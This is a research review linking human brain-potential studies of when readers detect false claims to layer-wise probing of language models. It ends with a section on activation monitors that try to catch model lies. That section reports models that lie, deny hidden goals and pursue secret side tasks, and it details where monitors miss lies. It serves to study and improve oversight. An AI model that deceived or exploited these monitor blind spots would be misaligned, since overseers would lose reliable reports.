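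In a later experiment with meaningful sentences, words inconsistent with the premises produced a long-lasting late positivity but no N400. Bonnefond and Van der Henst took this to mean that people treat an argument as a rule-governed sequence, so a wrong conclusion is more like a grammatical error than an odd word. This result is the best support for the idea that people detect violated inferences late.

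Oaksford (2015), in *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*, disagrees with that interpretation and cites two other experiments. Blanchette and El-Deredy recorded a strong N400 while people processed this type of argument, which suggests that the content of the premises matters. Bonnefond and other colleagues compared conditionals for which people can think of many exceptions with those for which they can think of few. For example, a car may fail to start because the battery is flat or the tank is empty. When exceptions came to mind easily, participants accepted the conclusion less often, their P3b was smaller and their N2, a negative peak at around 200 ms, was larger. Formal rules should not depend on how easily people think of exceptions, so Oaksford regards these results as evidence that people reason with probabilities and background knowledge.

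The N2 result also means that an inference can affect the brain's response earlier than a false fact does. This makes sense if the participants had already decided how far to trust the conclusion. ERP experiments measure time from the critical word, so they leave out any work the reader did during the premises.

The response to premises supports this explanation. *Reasoning from transitive premises* (2014) used statements such as "A is to the left of B" and "B is to the left of C". The second premise produced a P3b if the participant could combine it with the first, before any conclusion had appeared. Papageorgiou and colleagues also summarise an experiment on syllogisms by Qiu and colleagues, in which the second premise supplied the information the argument was missing. Reasoning then produced a negative response between 600 and 700 ms and a positive one between 2,500 and 3,000 ms. Reasoning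 takes up to several seconds from the moment the inference becomes possible.

Papageorgiou and colleagues compared valid arguments with Zeno's paradoxes, such as the argument that a moving arrow is motionless. The paradoxes produced a larger P300 at the front of the head, and the valid arguments produced a larger one at the back. But the researchers timed the response from a warning tone that followed the argument, so the result gives little evidence of when anyone noticed a faulty step.

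A P3b also does not prove that a deduction took place. Salto (2026) argues in *Logical Deductive Processes as Time Consuming Events* that expecting the second half of a conditional can match the form of modus ponens without being a deduction. Someone who has often heard a car start after the key turns would expect it to start again, without reasoning at all.

### Stories and the word "some"

Readers also draw inferences that logic doesn't guarantee. When a student in a story is stuck on an exam question and glances at the supervisors, most readers expect the student to cheat. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used short Chinese stories of this kind in *Delayed predictive inference integration with and revision by low-competitive inference alternatives*. In the revised version, the student then picked up the answer sheet and walked towards the supervisors. The final sentence ended with either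 "cheat" or "submit", the outcome that now fitted better.

Xu and colleagues report effects on four ERP components. They link the P300 to noticing the conflict, the N400 to fitting in the new outcome, the P600 to reanalysis, and a late frontal positivity to revising the old prediction. They conclude that revision is slow and gradual. However, they chose these interpretations in advance, so the order of the steps partly reflects the order in which the components usually appear. They also recorded the response one sentence after the conflict, when readers had already had time to revise their prediction.

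The word "some" gives a more precise test. "Some pictures contain cats" usually suggests that not all of them do, which linguists call a scalar implicature. *The Cost of the Epistemic Step* (Spychalska, Reimer and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which participants judged this sentence after seeing five pictures that all contained a cat. Some participants usually called it false because they took "some" to suggest "not all". In this group, the word "cats" produced an N400 and then a P600, compared with a word for an object that only some of the pictures contained. Others usually called the sentence true and showed neither effect.

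The same word after the same pictures produced different responses depending on how the person interpreted the sentence. Word association can hardly explain this difference. But participants could see the pictures and interpret "some" before the critical word arrived, so those with different interpretations could already expect different endings. Spychalska and colleagues attribute the P600 to reprocessing of the sentence in connection with its truth.

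Spychalska and colleagues made the inference harder in their 2021 experiments. Participants heard a player talk about a set of cards, two of which were face down. To decide whether "some" meant "not all", they had to consider what the player could know. One group adopted the "not all" reading only when the player could see all the relevant cards. When the player could not, and every visible card contained the object, this group showed a late negative response at the back of the head. Spychalska and colleagues interpret this response as the effort of reasoning about the speaker's knowledge. People who read "some" as "some and possibly all" showed an N400 effect instead, so the time course differed between people even in this task.

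### Whether facts come early and inferences late

When people read a false statement of a familiar fact, their brain potentials change within 300 to 390 ms, even if nobody has asked them to check it. But experiments with negation show that this early response often depends on how the words are related rather than whether the statement is true. The best candidate for a response to truth itself begins at 500 ms or later, and it appeared only in people who had to judge whether the statement was true. Readers may therefore judge even a simple fact late, or perhaps not at all if they have no reason to.

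The second half of the rule is weaker. The scalar implicature, the exceptions to a conditional and the predictable "not" changed responses at or before 400 ms. So did inductive inferences, in which people extend a property from some members of a category to others. *Neural Oscillation Profiles of a Premise Monotonicity Effect During Semantic Category-Based Induction* found that the number of premises affected the response to congruent conclusions between 250 and 450 ms, with a separate slow negativity lasting until 1,050 ms. *FN400 amplitudes reveal the differentiation of semantic inferences* found that responses to congruent and incongruent conclusions differed between 250 and 400 ms.

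A better rule would be that readers detect a false claim late when they still have work to do after the critical word. If the premises already determine the conclusion, readers can notice a wrong one as quickly as they notice "white" in the claim that Dutch trains are white. They take longer when the critical word supplies the last piece of information they need, because they can't start working out whether the claim is true until they read it. Negated facts also fit this rule, because readers can't prepare for the ending when a "not" leaves it open.

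Facts and inferences are even harder to compare because readers were given different tasks. In the experiments on Dutch trains, stripy ladybirds and jewellery shops, people only had to read and answer occasional comprehension questions. In those on exceptions to conditionals and on "some", they had to make a judgement. Being asked to verify a claim can itself produce a late response, so the instructions may partly explain why responses to inferences came late. None of these experiments included a fair test, in which the same people would read false factual claims and false conclusions ending in the same word, once with and once without having to judge them.

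## What studies of layer timing can learn from brain potentials

Researchers who record brain potentials have long argued over how to tell when a reader notices that something is wrong. Many of their mistakes have close counterparts in studies of layers. A few groups have compared models and readers directly, by giving models the kind of sentence that produces an N400 in people or by matching layers to reading times.

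### An N400 experiment on Phi-2

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025), in *In Machina N400*, asked at which layer a model first registers an impossible sentence ending. They ran 1,520 sentences through Phi-2, a model with 32 layers and 2.7 billion parameters. Half ended plausibly, as in "The baker near the school bakes bread", and half ended impossibly, with "sunlight" in place of "bread". They used a classifier at each layer to tell the two kinds apart. Its AUROC was reliably above chance in layers 18 to 30 and peaked at 0.723 at layer 22, or 69% of depth. They see a parallel with accounts of reading in which people analyse a sentence's grammar before they register that it doesn't make sense.

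The classifier was very weak, however. For each sentence and layer, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou gave it only the average of all the numbers in all the tokens' vectors. Phi-2's vectors have 2,560 numbers, so a sentence of eight tokens was reduced from 20,480 numbers to one. If an anomaly raises some of these numbers and lowers others by the same amount, the average doesn't change. Most of the average is also the same for both versions of a sentence, because their vectors are identical for every token before the final noun. Adding the median, the variance and two measures of the distribution's shape did not help, but these also discard which number belongs to which dimension. An ordinary probe with one weight per dimension, applied only to the last token's vector, might find the signal well before layer 18.

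Another of their measurements suggests that the early layers do differ. From the variances λ along the main directions in which a layer's states vary, they calculated

participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

which is 1 if the states vary along a single direction and 10 if they vary equally along ten. In layers 1 to 6, the ratio was higher for the impossible sentences, by up to 1.9 at layer 5. The two curves met at layer 12, and from there the impossible sentences had the slightly lower ratio. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou report no significance test for this difference. It could also come from the nouns themselves, since a more varied set of final words would spread the states out before the model had related any of them to a baker.

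The same problem would affect a stronger probe. If words such as "sunlight" and "gravity" appear only as impossible endings, a probe can succeed in the first layers by detecting the word. Dudschig and colleagues avoided this in their work with readers by keeping the critical word the same and changing the subject of the sentence. Researchers could do the same with Phi-2 by ending a plausible sentence about a baker and an impossible one about a painter with the same noun.

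### Grammar, meaning and common sense in RoBERTa

An older experiment compared several kinds of anomaly. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, studied BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three models with 12 layers each. They trained no classifier on anomalies. At each layer, they fitted a multivariate bell curve to the states from 1,000 ordinary English sentences and counted a new state as surprising if it lay far out in the tail. For pairs of normal and anomalous sentences, they then calculated

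surprisal gap = average difference in surprise / standard deviation of the differences

In RoBERTa, the gap opened at different layers for different anomalies:

| Anomaly | Example | Where the gap appears |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | The cats won't eating the food | From layers 3–4 |
| Semantic | The cats won't bake the food | From layer 9 |
| Commonsense | Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime | At no layer |

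RoBERTa had information about what is plausible, even though the bell curve didn't detect it in the last row. When Li and colleagues blanked out the critical word, RoBERTa gave the sensible candidate a higher probability than the other one in 94% of the pairs about prosecutors and similar cases. The semantic signal might therefore also start before layer 9 in a form that this method can't detect.

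Only RoBERTa showed this order, because BERT and XLNet showed a gap only for grammatical errors. Even in RoBERTa, one set of semantic anomalies, with sentences like "The pilot amazed the airplane", produced a gap as early as the grammatical errors did. BERT and RoBERTa also process a sentence in both directions, so the state over "bake" can draw on words that come after it. Phi-2 is closer to a person reading word by word in that respect.

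### Reading times and the depth of a prediction

Other researchers match layers to human measurements of different speeds. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) did this with 21 models of up to 66 billion parameters. They used the logit lens and the tuned lens to calculate from each layer how surprising each word was. Then they tested how much this surprisal improved a prediction of human effort that already accounted for word length and frequency.

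Their fast measures were gaze duration, the time the eyes first spend on a word (around 200 ms), and self-paced reading, in which people press a button for the next word. Their slow measures were the N400 and the Maze task, in which people choose between two possible next words. Across all the data, gaze and self-paced reading fitted shallower layers, while the N400 and Maze fitted deeper ones. The individual datasets are less tidy. This selection gives the fifth of the stack with the best average fit:

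| Texts | Human measure | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories | Self-paced reading | 20–40% | 0–20% |
| Natural Stories | Maze | 80–100% | 80–100% |
| ZuCo | Gaze duration | 20–40% | 0–20% |
| ZuCo | N400 | 60–80% | 40–60% |
| UCL | Gaze duration | 20–40% | 0–20% |
| UCL | N400 | 0–20% | 80–100% |
| Filler sentences | Gaze duration | 80–100% | 80–100% |

The ZuCo rows are the most convincing, because the same people supplied both measures at the same time. In the UCL data, the layers that best match the N400 shift from the bottom of the stack to the top when the lens changes, although the two lenses agree on the top fifth if the analysis covers only words at the end of a clause. An exploratory analysis that added the P600 and other measures did not confirm the link between slow responses and deep layers.

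Speed may not explain the link. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that surprisal from early layers resembles the surprisal of a simple model that uses only the previous word, and that this resemblance fades steadily with depth. A measure could therefore fit deep layers because it depends on more of the context, however long it takes. Later work by Kuribayashi and other colleagues supports this reading. It found that shallow layers fit ordinary reading better, while deeper layers better fit the difficulty of grammatically tricky constructions, according to the summary by Hayakawa and Saggion in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026).

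Another obstacle to treating these layers as time after a word is that a lens estimates the word's probability from the state at the previous token, which the model computes without access to the word. The depth of the best layer therefore describes how refined the prediction was. The N400 is a response to the word after it arrives, and so is any verdict on a claim that the word completes.

Hayakawa and Saggion compared 12 newer models with gaze times from people reading English as a second language. For each model, they calculated an average layer, weighting each layer by how well its surprisal fitted the data. For readers with a large vocabulary, all 12 models had a deeper average layer for total gaze time, which includes later returns to the word, than for first-pass gaze time. The difference averaged only 5% of model depth. In some models the fit peaked at several layers, so the average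 can fall on a layer where the fit is poor.

In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) predicted reading times from the full state at each layer, without the lens. In English, states from early layers predicted first-fixation and gaze durations better than ordinary surprisal did, but surprisal better predicted total reading time. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, single numbers such as surprisal often predicted reading times at least as well as the full states.

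In these studies, each layer gets one score for a whole text. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, instead gave each word its own depth. With sᵢ for the surprisal of a word according to layer i and L for the number of layers, they defined its resolution depth as

D = Σ vᵢ·|sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|, with vᵢ = (i − ½)/L

D is the average depth at which the surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change. For example, suppose the surprisal of a word in a four-layer model goes from 12 at the embedding to 7, 5, 4 and 2. The changes are 5, 2, 1 and 2, at depths of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so D is 0.375.

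Across eight collections of reading data and ten models, people spent longer on words with a higher D than on equally surprising words with a lower D. The effect disappeared when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the layers. But it was small. Adding D improved predictions of reading times 2.1% as much as adding surprisal did, and the gain for GPT-2 models came almost entirely from one collection. Treating the eight collections as a sample of possible texts gave an average gain that was not distinguishable from zero. The words that resolve late are mostly short, common ones such as "and" and "in", so the measure has little to do with facts.

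Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, come closer to the question of when a model settles something. They defined the time to decision as the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead of a chosen wrong one. For the capital of Illinois, for example, the correct answer is Springfield and the tempting wrong one is Chicago, the state's largest city. Decisions generally came at later layers when there was a tempting wrong answer, and some mid-sized models favoured that answer in their middle layers before switching. Decisions also came later for syllogisms whose validity conflicts with what people believe, but without clearer signs of an initial preference for the wrong answer. In many cases, adding measures of this kind predicted people's accuracy and response times better than the last layer's probabilities alone. Hu and colleagues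 compare summaries of the whole process and do not try to match particular layers to particular moments in human processing.

### Dating an effect by layer

A signal's peak is easier to measure than its onset, but it doesn't show when the signal first appears. In Phi-2, the reliable signal starts four layers before its peak. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on city statements is nearly perfect at layer 4, although true and false statements are furthest apart at layer 12. Anyone who compares the onset of one task's signal with the peak of another's will find a delay even if the two signals develop identically.

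Comparing onsets with onsets doesn't fully solve this, because a weak signal crosses a fixed threshold later than a strong one, as it did in the recordings of Dudschig and colleagues. Suppose the signals for facts and for sums both start to rise from an AUROC of 0.5 at layer 4. The signal for facts gains 0.1 per layer and levels off at 1.0, and the signal for sums gains 0.05 per layer and levels off at 0.75. With a threshold of 0.7, the onset is layer 6 for facts and layer 8 for sums, yet both signals reach half of their total rise midway between layers 6 and 7. This matters for the contrast between recall and counting, since the counting signal levels off near 0.8. Reporting the layer where each signal reaches half of its own rise, alongside the layer where it crosses a fixed threshold, would show how much of a delay is due to signal strength.

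The choice of threshold can move an onset across most of the network. In the four-layer example, surprisal reaches half of its total change after layer 1 but 90% only after layer 4. In the real models Riccio and Maturo tested, 60% to 89% of words, depending on the model, reached 90% of their total change in surprisal only in the top fifth of the layers, while the typical D was between 0.38 and 0.50. They chose the weighted average for that reason.

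The amount of data matters as much as the threshold. When a probe has learned nothing, its AUROC on n true and n false statements scatters around 0.5 with a standard error of about

√(1/(6n))

The standard error of AUROC at chance is 0.058 with 50 statements of each kind and 0.014 with 800. If an onset must be two standard errors above chance, the threshold is an AUROC of about 0.62 for the small set and 0.53 for the large one. A signal that starts to rise at layer 5 and gains 0.02 per layer would then have its onset placed at layer 11 with the small set and layer 7 with the large one. ERP researchers face the same problem whenever one condition has fewer usable trials than another. The remedy is to use the same number of statements for every task and test an equally strong probe on each.

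The range of layers 18 to 30 in Phi-2 comes from a cluster-based permutation test, a standard tool in ERP research. In outline, it works like this:

1. At each layer, calculate t, the average AUROC minus 0.5, divided by its standard error.
2. Join neighbouring layers with a t above a cut-off (2.78 in this case) into clusters, and add up the t values in each cluster.
3. Flip the signs of the results at random many times, and record the largest cluster that arises by chance.
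4. Count a real cluster as significant if chance rarely produces one as large.

The test guards against false alarms from checking 32 layers, but its p-value applies to the cluster as a whole. It supports the conclusion that the endings make a difference at some layer, but doesn't establish that the difference starts at layer 18. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) made this argument for brain recordings in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect latency or location*. If the standard error is 0.014, as it is at Phi-2's peak, a layer must have an AUROC of about 0.54 to pass the cut-off, so the cluster would leave out a real signal of 0.53 at layers 14 to 17. Conversely, a layer with no signal will join a strong cluster next to it if it passes the cut-off by chance. To estimate where the difference starts, researchers could draw many random samples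 of the sentences, find the starting layer in each, and report the range that contains 95% of the results.

Research on brain potentials also shows that knowing when a signal occurs is not enough to establish what it means. Early ERP research linked the N400 to meaning and the P600 to grammar, but later experiments found too many exceptions for either label to hold. Li and colleagues cite this history to warn against assigning grammar to RoBERTa's early layers and meaning to its late ones. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a bump at layer 14 could reflect the judgment of a simple fact, the meaning of a negated phrase, the result of a sum or something else, since all three signals emerge or peak within two layers of it. Likewise, Phi-2's peak at layer 22 could reflect that "sunlight" is impossible to bake or just that it is an improbable word. Testing endings that are rare but possible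 would help separate these two explanations.

ERP research also offers a better way to test whether a signal is stable. King and Dehaene (2014), in *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations*, describe a method in which researchers train a classifier on brain activity at one moment and test it at every other moment. If it works only near the moment of training, the brain's representation keeps changing. If it works over a long stretch, the representation persists. The same can be done with layers, because the vectors have the same length throughout the stack. For 32 layers, this gives a grid of 1,024 scores. Here is a small version with invented AUROC values:

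| Trained at | Tested at layer 4 | Tested at layer 12 | Tested at layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Layer 12 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Layer 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Researchers who trained and tested each probe at the same layer would see only the three perfect scores on the diagonal and conclude that the model has settled the claim by layer 4. The rest of the grid shows that the signal at layer 4 differs from the lasting one, which starts by layer 12. Such a grid is more informative than the cosine similarity between probes, which can be low even when two probes rank statements in the same order. Researchers would first have to centre and rescale each layer's states, or a probe could fail merely because the states had shifted or grown.

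A lasting pattern in the grid is weaker evidence of ongoing processing in a language model than in a brain. A pattern of brain activity fades unless something sustains it, whereas information in the residual stream persists by default. A probe that works from layer 12 to layer 28 may therefore be reading something that no layer has used since layer 12.

ERP researchers also subtract the voltage just before the critical word, and a similar check on language models takes almost no extra work. Researchers can run a truth probe on the token before the deciding word, where the text does not yet determine whether the statement is true. If the probe beats chance there on a balanced set of statements, it is picking up a flaw in the dataset.

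### Negation in readers and in probes

The findings of the two fields are most alike on negation. In the sentences about sparrows, the N400 followed how closely the words were associated, regardless of whether the sentence was true. Truth probes trained on affirmative statements also seem to follow word association regardless of truth when applied to negated statements in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B.

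The analogy breaks down in the details because researchers measure the N400 voltage directly, whereas a probe's direction depends on its training data. A probe trained on negated statements does well in the early layers, so those layers contain the information that distinguishes true from false negations. The reversal arises only when a probe is trained on one kind of sentence and tested on the other. A fairer human comparison would train a classifier on the whole pattern of brain activity after affirmative sentences and test it on negated ones. If its scores also reversed at 400 ms and recovered by 800 ms, the resemblance would go beyond word association.

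Experiments on readers suggest testing truth probes on more natural denials. The N400 did depend on whether a denial was true when the context gave the denial a purpose, as in the sentence about scuba diving. Researchers have mostly tested these probes on bare denials such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", which hardly anyone would have a reason to write. If probes trained on affirmative statements did not reverse at layer 7 when tested on more natural denials, the odd test sentences would partly explain the reversal seen so far.

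### Why layers are not milliseconds

The strongest evidence that layers correspond to time in the brain comes from electrodes on its surface. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, recorded brain activity in nine epilepsy patients as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. For each of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, they used the model's state for each word to predict the brain's response at intervals from two seconds before the word to two seconds after it. In the inferior frontal gyrus, a region involved in grammar and meaning, deeper layers best predicted the response at later times (r = 0.85). The same order appeared in two other language areas and, in a replication, with Llama 2.

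The result is about order and doesn't give a rate for converting layers into milliseconds. Several layers reached their best prediction at the same moment, and an area closer to the auditory cortex showed no clear order. The main analysis covered only words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly, which excludes nearly every false or impossible ending. The significance tests also treated the 48 layers as independent observations, but neighbouring layers have very similar states, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values imply.

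The layer that best fits the brain also varies. In Goldstein and colleagues' recordings it was layer 22 of GPT-2 XL, but *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* reports layer 7 of the same model for magnetic recordings made outside the head. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* found that the best layer comes relatively earlier in larger models. If the middle layer of one model corresponded to 400 ms, the middle layer of a larger model would correspond to a different time.

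A model runs every layer for every sentence, and a given layer takes about as long for an easy claim as for a hard one. People can respond sooner or later, and they can look back at an earlier word. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou also list feedback among the features of brains that current models largely lack. A brain area that responds at 200 ms can receive signals from other areas and respond again at 600 ms, so a late brain potential may come from the same area responding a second time. Within a forward pass, layer 20 can't send anything back to layer 10. A later signal in a model therefore has more layers contributing to it, whereas a late signal in a reader may reflect a delay, repeated processing or a decision to check.

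Researchers could avoid converting milliseconds into layers by comparing the order of several conditions. They could give readers and models the same false facts, faulty sums and negated statements, matched for the final word, and test whether the conditions that take readers longest are also the ones whose truth value can first be decoded at the deepest layers.

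## What the timing means for monitors that read internal states

A monitor that reads internal states is a probe that runs while a model answers questions or operates software. It computes a score from the internal state at a chosen point and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The layer where a probe can first read the model's verdict varies with the claim, so a probe at the wrong layer can miss falsehoods without any sign that it has failed.

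### Four choices in building a monitor

The usual starting point for a monitor is to collect labelled examples, save the model's state at one layer, and fit a logistic regression to the saved states (Tillman and Mossing, 2025, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*). The engineer has to choose the training claims, layer, token position and threshold.

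A probe's training claims determine what it detects, and a narrow set makes it more likely to learn a shortcut. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a falsehood. They tested their probes on AI agents that secretly pursued a side task. Detection improved as they increased the training data from 3,000 to about 153,000 transcripts, without levelling off.

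Poulis and colleagues found that the layer where true and false statements separate best differs between tasks, so no single layer is best for monitoring every kind of claim.

The token position determines how much of the text the state can reflect. A monitor can read the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered, or average the states over the whole answer. Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question after the answer, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", and fill in the reply themselves. Their score is

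contrast = probe score after "Yes." − probe score after "No."

The subtraction removes whatever the context adds to both scores.

A monitor's threshold sets the balance between missed lies and false alarms. When lies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor flags few honest answers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, and a monitor catches 80 of them while flagging 1% of the honest answers. Only about 7% of its roughly 1,080 alarms are real. AUROC doesn't show this problem, because it doesn't depend on how common lies are.

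### What silence means at layer 12

Consider a monitor that reads only layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed in the closely related Llama-3-8B. A probe at this layer separates true from false statements of simple city facts almost perfectly. But the signal for one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" is still forming there, and Poulis and colleagues report an AUROC of only about 0.65 for them.

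If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, AUROC can be converted into a rate of detection:

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The table uses 0.99 for "almost perfect" and assumes that half of the claims are false. For each kind of claim, the threshold flags 5% of the true ones.

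| | Simple facts | One-step sums |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at layer 12 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Distance d | 3.29 | 0.54 |
| False claims that the monitor flags | 95% | 14% |
| Share of unflagged claims that are false | 5% | 48% |

Before the monitor runs, a claim has a 50% chance of being false. If the monitor doesn't flag the claim, that chance drops to 5% for a claim about a city but only to 48% for a claim about a sum, so the user learns almost nothing about whether the sum is right.

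A real monitor could do worse than the one in the example, where the score of 0.65 comes from a probe trained on sums and each kind of claim has its own threshold. A probe trained only on cities would apply a direction learned from one task to another, with a threshold that may not suit the new task. At layers 4 to 10, a monitor trained only on affirmative statements would also flag true denials and miss false ones.

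Moving to a later layer helps with both kinds of claim. At layer 25, a probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on one-step sums separated true from false sums well and reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and two-fact city statements. But true and false equations with two or three operations still overlapped heavily at that layer. An engineer could test the monitor separately on each kind of claim and have it return "not checked" where it performs poorly. This would need a second classifier to identify the kind of claim, which is easier for a sum than for an inference hidden in ordinary prose.

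### Why a lie is not the same as a false claim

The monitor in this example checks claims against the facts, but many safety monitors are supposed to catch lies, which depend on what the model believes. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia makes a false claim when it says so, but it isn't lying. It would be lying if it named Canberra to mislead someone, even though that claim is true.

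Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore train their probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

- The context clearly establishes the fact, for example in the output of a tool the model has just used.
- The model reliably gives a different answer once the researchers remove the pressure or incentive to lie.
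- The model's training instilled the belief.

Someone reading the transcript can identify the lie only in the first case. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the third case with two versions of a model, only one of which had a hidden goal. Both denied having it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe distinguished the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. A classifier that checks statements against an encyclopedia could not make this distinction.

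When a model lies, what it takes to be true and what it is going to say may also form at different depths. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* shows that a probe can easily fail to distinguish them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged 97% of affirmative statements correctly when told to be truthful and 10% when told to answer incorrectly. Under either instruction, probes could predict whether it would answer True or False, with the best accuracy near layer 14 of 32.

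The paper's probes learned to predict the model's answers. When a model reverses nearly every answer, this is the same task as predicting the facts with the labels swapped, so high accuracy doesn't show whether layer 14 represents the facts or the coming answer. The results therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that the factual signal remains after the instruction and later layers reverse the answer. A monitor that detects only the coming answer can't distinguish an honest "False" from a dishonest one.

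The shift between truthful and deceptive states was sharpest around layers 10 to 15. Because the deceptive prompt contained words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", a monitor trained on this shift might detect instructions to lie and miss lies the model tells without being instructed to.

### Four kinds of lie at two depths

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether a deeper layer is better for catching lies. They used Mistral-Small-3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, and compared states at 20% and 66% of depth. An earlier benchmark called Liars' Bench had used the shallower depth, and other work had found that signals of deception peak near the deeper one. They trained probes on clear truths and outright fabrications, then tested them on four kinds of lie from the benchmark:

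- **Persona:** the model has to convince the user of something untrue about itself, such as that it is human.
- **Secret:** the model has learned the user's gender and denies knowing it.
- **Wrong choice:** in a harmful context, such as a request for help with a biological weapon, the model picks an answer that it otherwise rejects.
- **Denied knowledge:** the model says it can't answer a hazardous question, although it can.

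The table gives the AUROC of a logistic regression probe. The last two columns show a reference probe trained on half of the lies in each set and tested on the other half.

| Kind of lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Reference, 20% | Reference, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denied knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

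Monitoring the deeper layer made lies about a persona easier to detect but wrong choices harder. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that lies told in harmful contexts are mixed with refusals and other safety-related cues, which deeper layers may weaken.

The numbers better fit the explanation that the information about these lies was still there at 66% of depth, but the direction learned from fabrications pointed the wrong way. An AUROC of 0.31 means that the probe usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would give 0.69, slightly better than the 0.64 from the shallower layer. The reference probe also did better at the deeper layer, although the comparison is imperfect because it read the state after a follow-up question rather than the answer itself. For denied knowledge, reversing the scores would give 0.86 and 0.87, so the probe separates these lies well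 at both depths but labels them backwards.

An operator can't just reverse the scores, because the same probe at the same layer gives correct scores for personas. To know when to reverse them, the operator would need to know what kind of lie to expect. Moustafa and colleagues propose training a separate probe for each kind of context and adding a mechanism that chooses between them.

The wrong-choice lies also show that a catch rate can be misleading on its own. With a threshold of 0.5, the deeper probe flagged 76% of them, but its AUROC of 0.31 implies that it flagged at least 59% of the honest answers too. The AUROC is the share of pairs of a lie and an honest answer in which the lie scores higher. Every flagged lie scores higher than every unflagged honest answer, so if the probe flagged a fraction f of the honest answers, the AUROC must be at least 0.76 × (1 − f). Since the AUROC is only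 0.31, f must be at least 0.59.

The type of lie used for training also made a difference. Moustafa and colleagues trained further probes on exaggerations, omissions, or a mixture of all three types. No type was best throughout, and the mixture was never the best. Hollinsworth and colleagues did benefit from varied data, but their dataset was over a hundred times larger than the 1,000 examples used in this experiment, and a mixture that small contains few examples of each type. Moustafa and colleagues tested only two depths in one model and ran no significance tests, so the smaller differences in the table may be noise.

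### Averaging the scores of all layers

If no single layer suits every claim, a monitor could read all of them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, tested a simple way to do this. At the last token of the prompt, they trained a separate logistic probe for every layer, using the output of the attention head that worked best there. The monitor's score is the plain average

L̄ = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₘ)/m

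where Lᵢ is the raw score of layer i's probe, before the sigmoid, and m is the number of layers.

The average had a higher AUROC than the single layer that had worked best on the training data. This held in all 18 combinations of six models and three sets of true and false statements. The gains ranged from 0.55 to 5.15 points, on a scale where a perfect score is 100, and the mean AUROC rose from 87.5 to 89.7.

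Choosing one layer was unreliable as well as less accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the layer most often selected was 28 for one set of statements, 21 for another and 13 for the third. For Qwen2.5-7B on one set, five samples of the training data each led to a different layer.

Averaging helps because the layers make partly different errors. If all m scores separate true from false equally well, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging multiplies the size of the error by

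√((1 + (m − 1)·ρ)/m)

With 32 layers and a correlation of 0.8 between their errors, the error of the average is 0.90 times that of a single layer, so the separation relative to the error improves by about 11%. Guo and colleagues also measured an average improvement of about 11%. Real layers aren't equally good, so the match is only a plausibility check, but it shows that one should expect a modest gain. Most of a layer's errors are shared with its neighbours, and averaging can't remove those.

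Guo and colleagues tried giving better layers more weight, using the weights that maximise the separation between true and false statements on the training data. The weighted score was always within 0.72 points of the plain average, and over all combinations it was 0.08 points worse. For 32 layers, calculating the weights requires estimating 528 variances and covariances. When Guo and colleagues fitted the weights on a sixteenth of the data, the weighted score fell below the plain average in every case, by up to 9.2 points. A standard correction for small samples removed most of that loss.

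Averaging therefore means the engineer doesn't have to choose one layer, and it reduces errors that differ between layers. It helps less when a monitor has to handle mixed claims. Guo and colleagues trained and tested on the same set of statements each time, so their results don't show how well the average works on a new kind of claim. They ruled out statement length as an explanation but did not compare their scores with a word-only baseline.

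Including early layers could also make the average less accurate. A layer 12 probe trained on facts and sums together would learn large weights from the facts, so its scores on sums would be mostly noise. Early probes trained without negated statements would pull the average in the wrong direction on those statements. A probe that finds no pattern in its training data would hardly affect the average, because its scores would be near zero.

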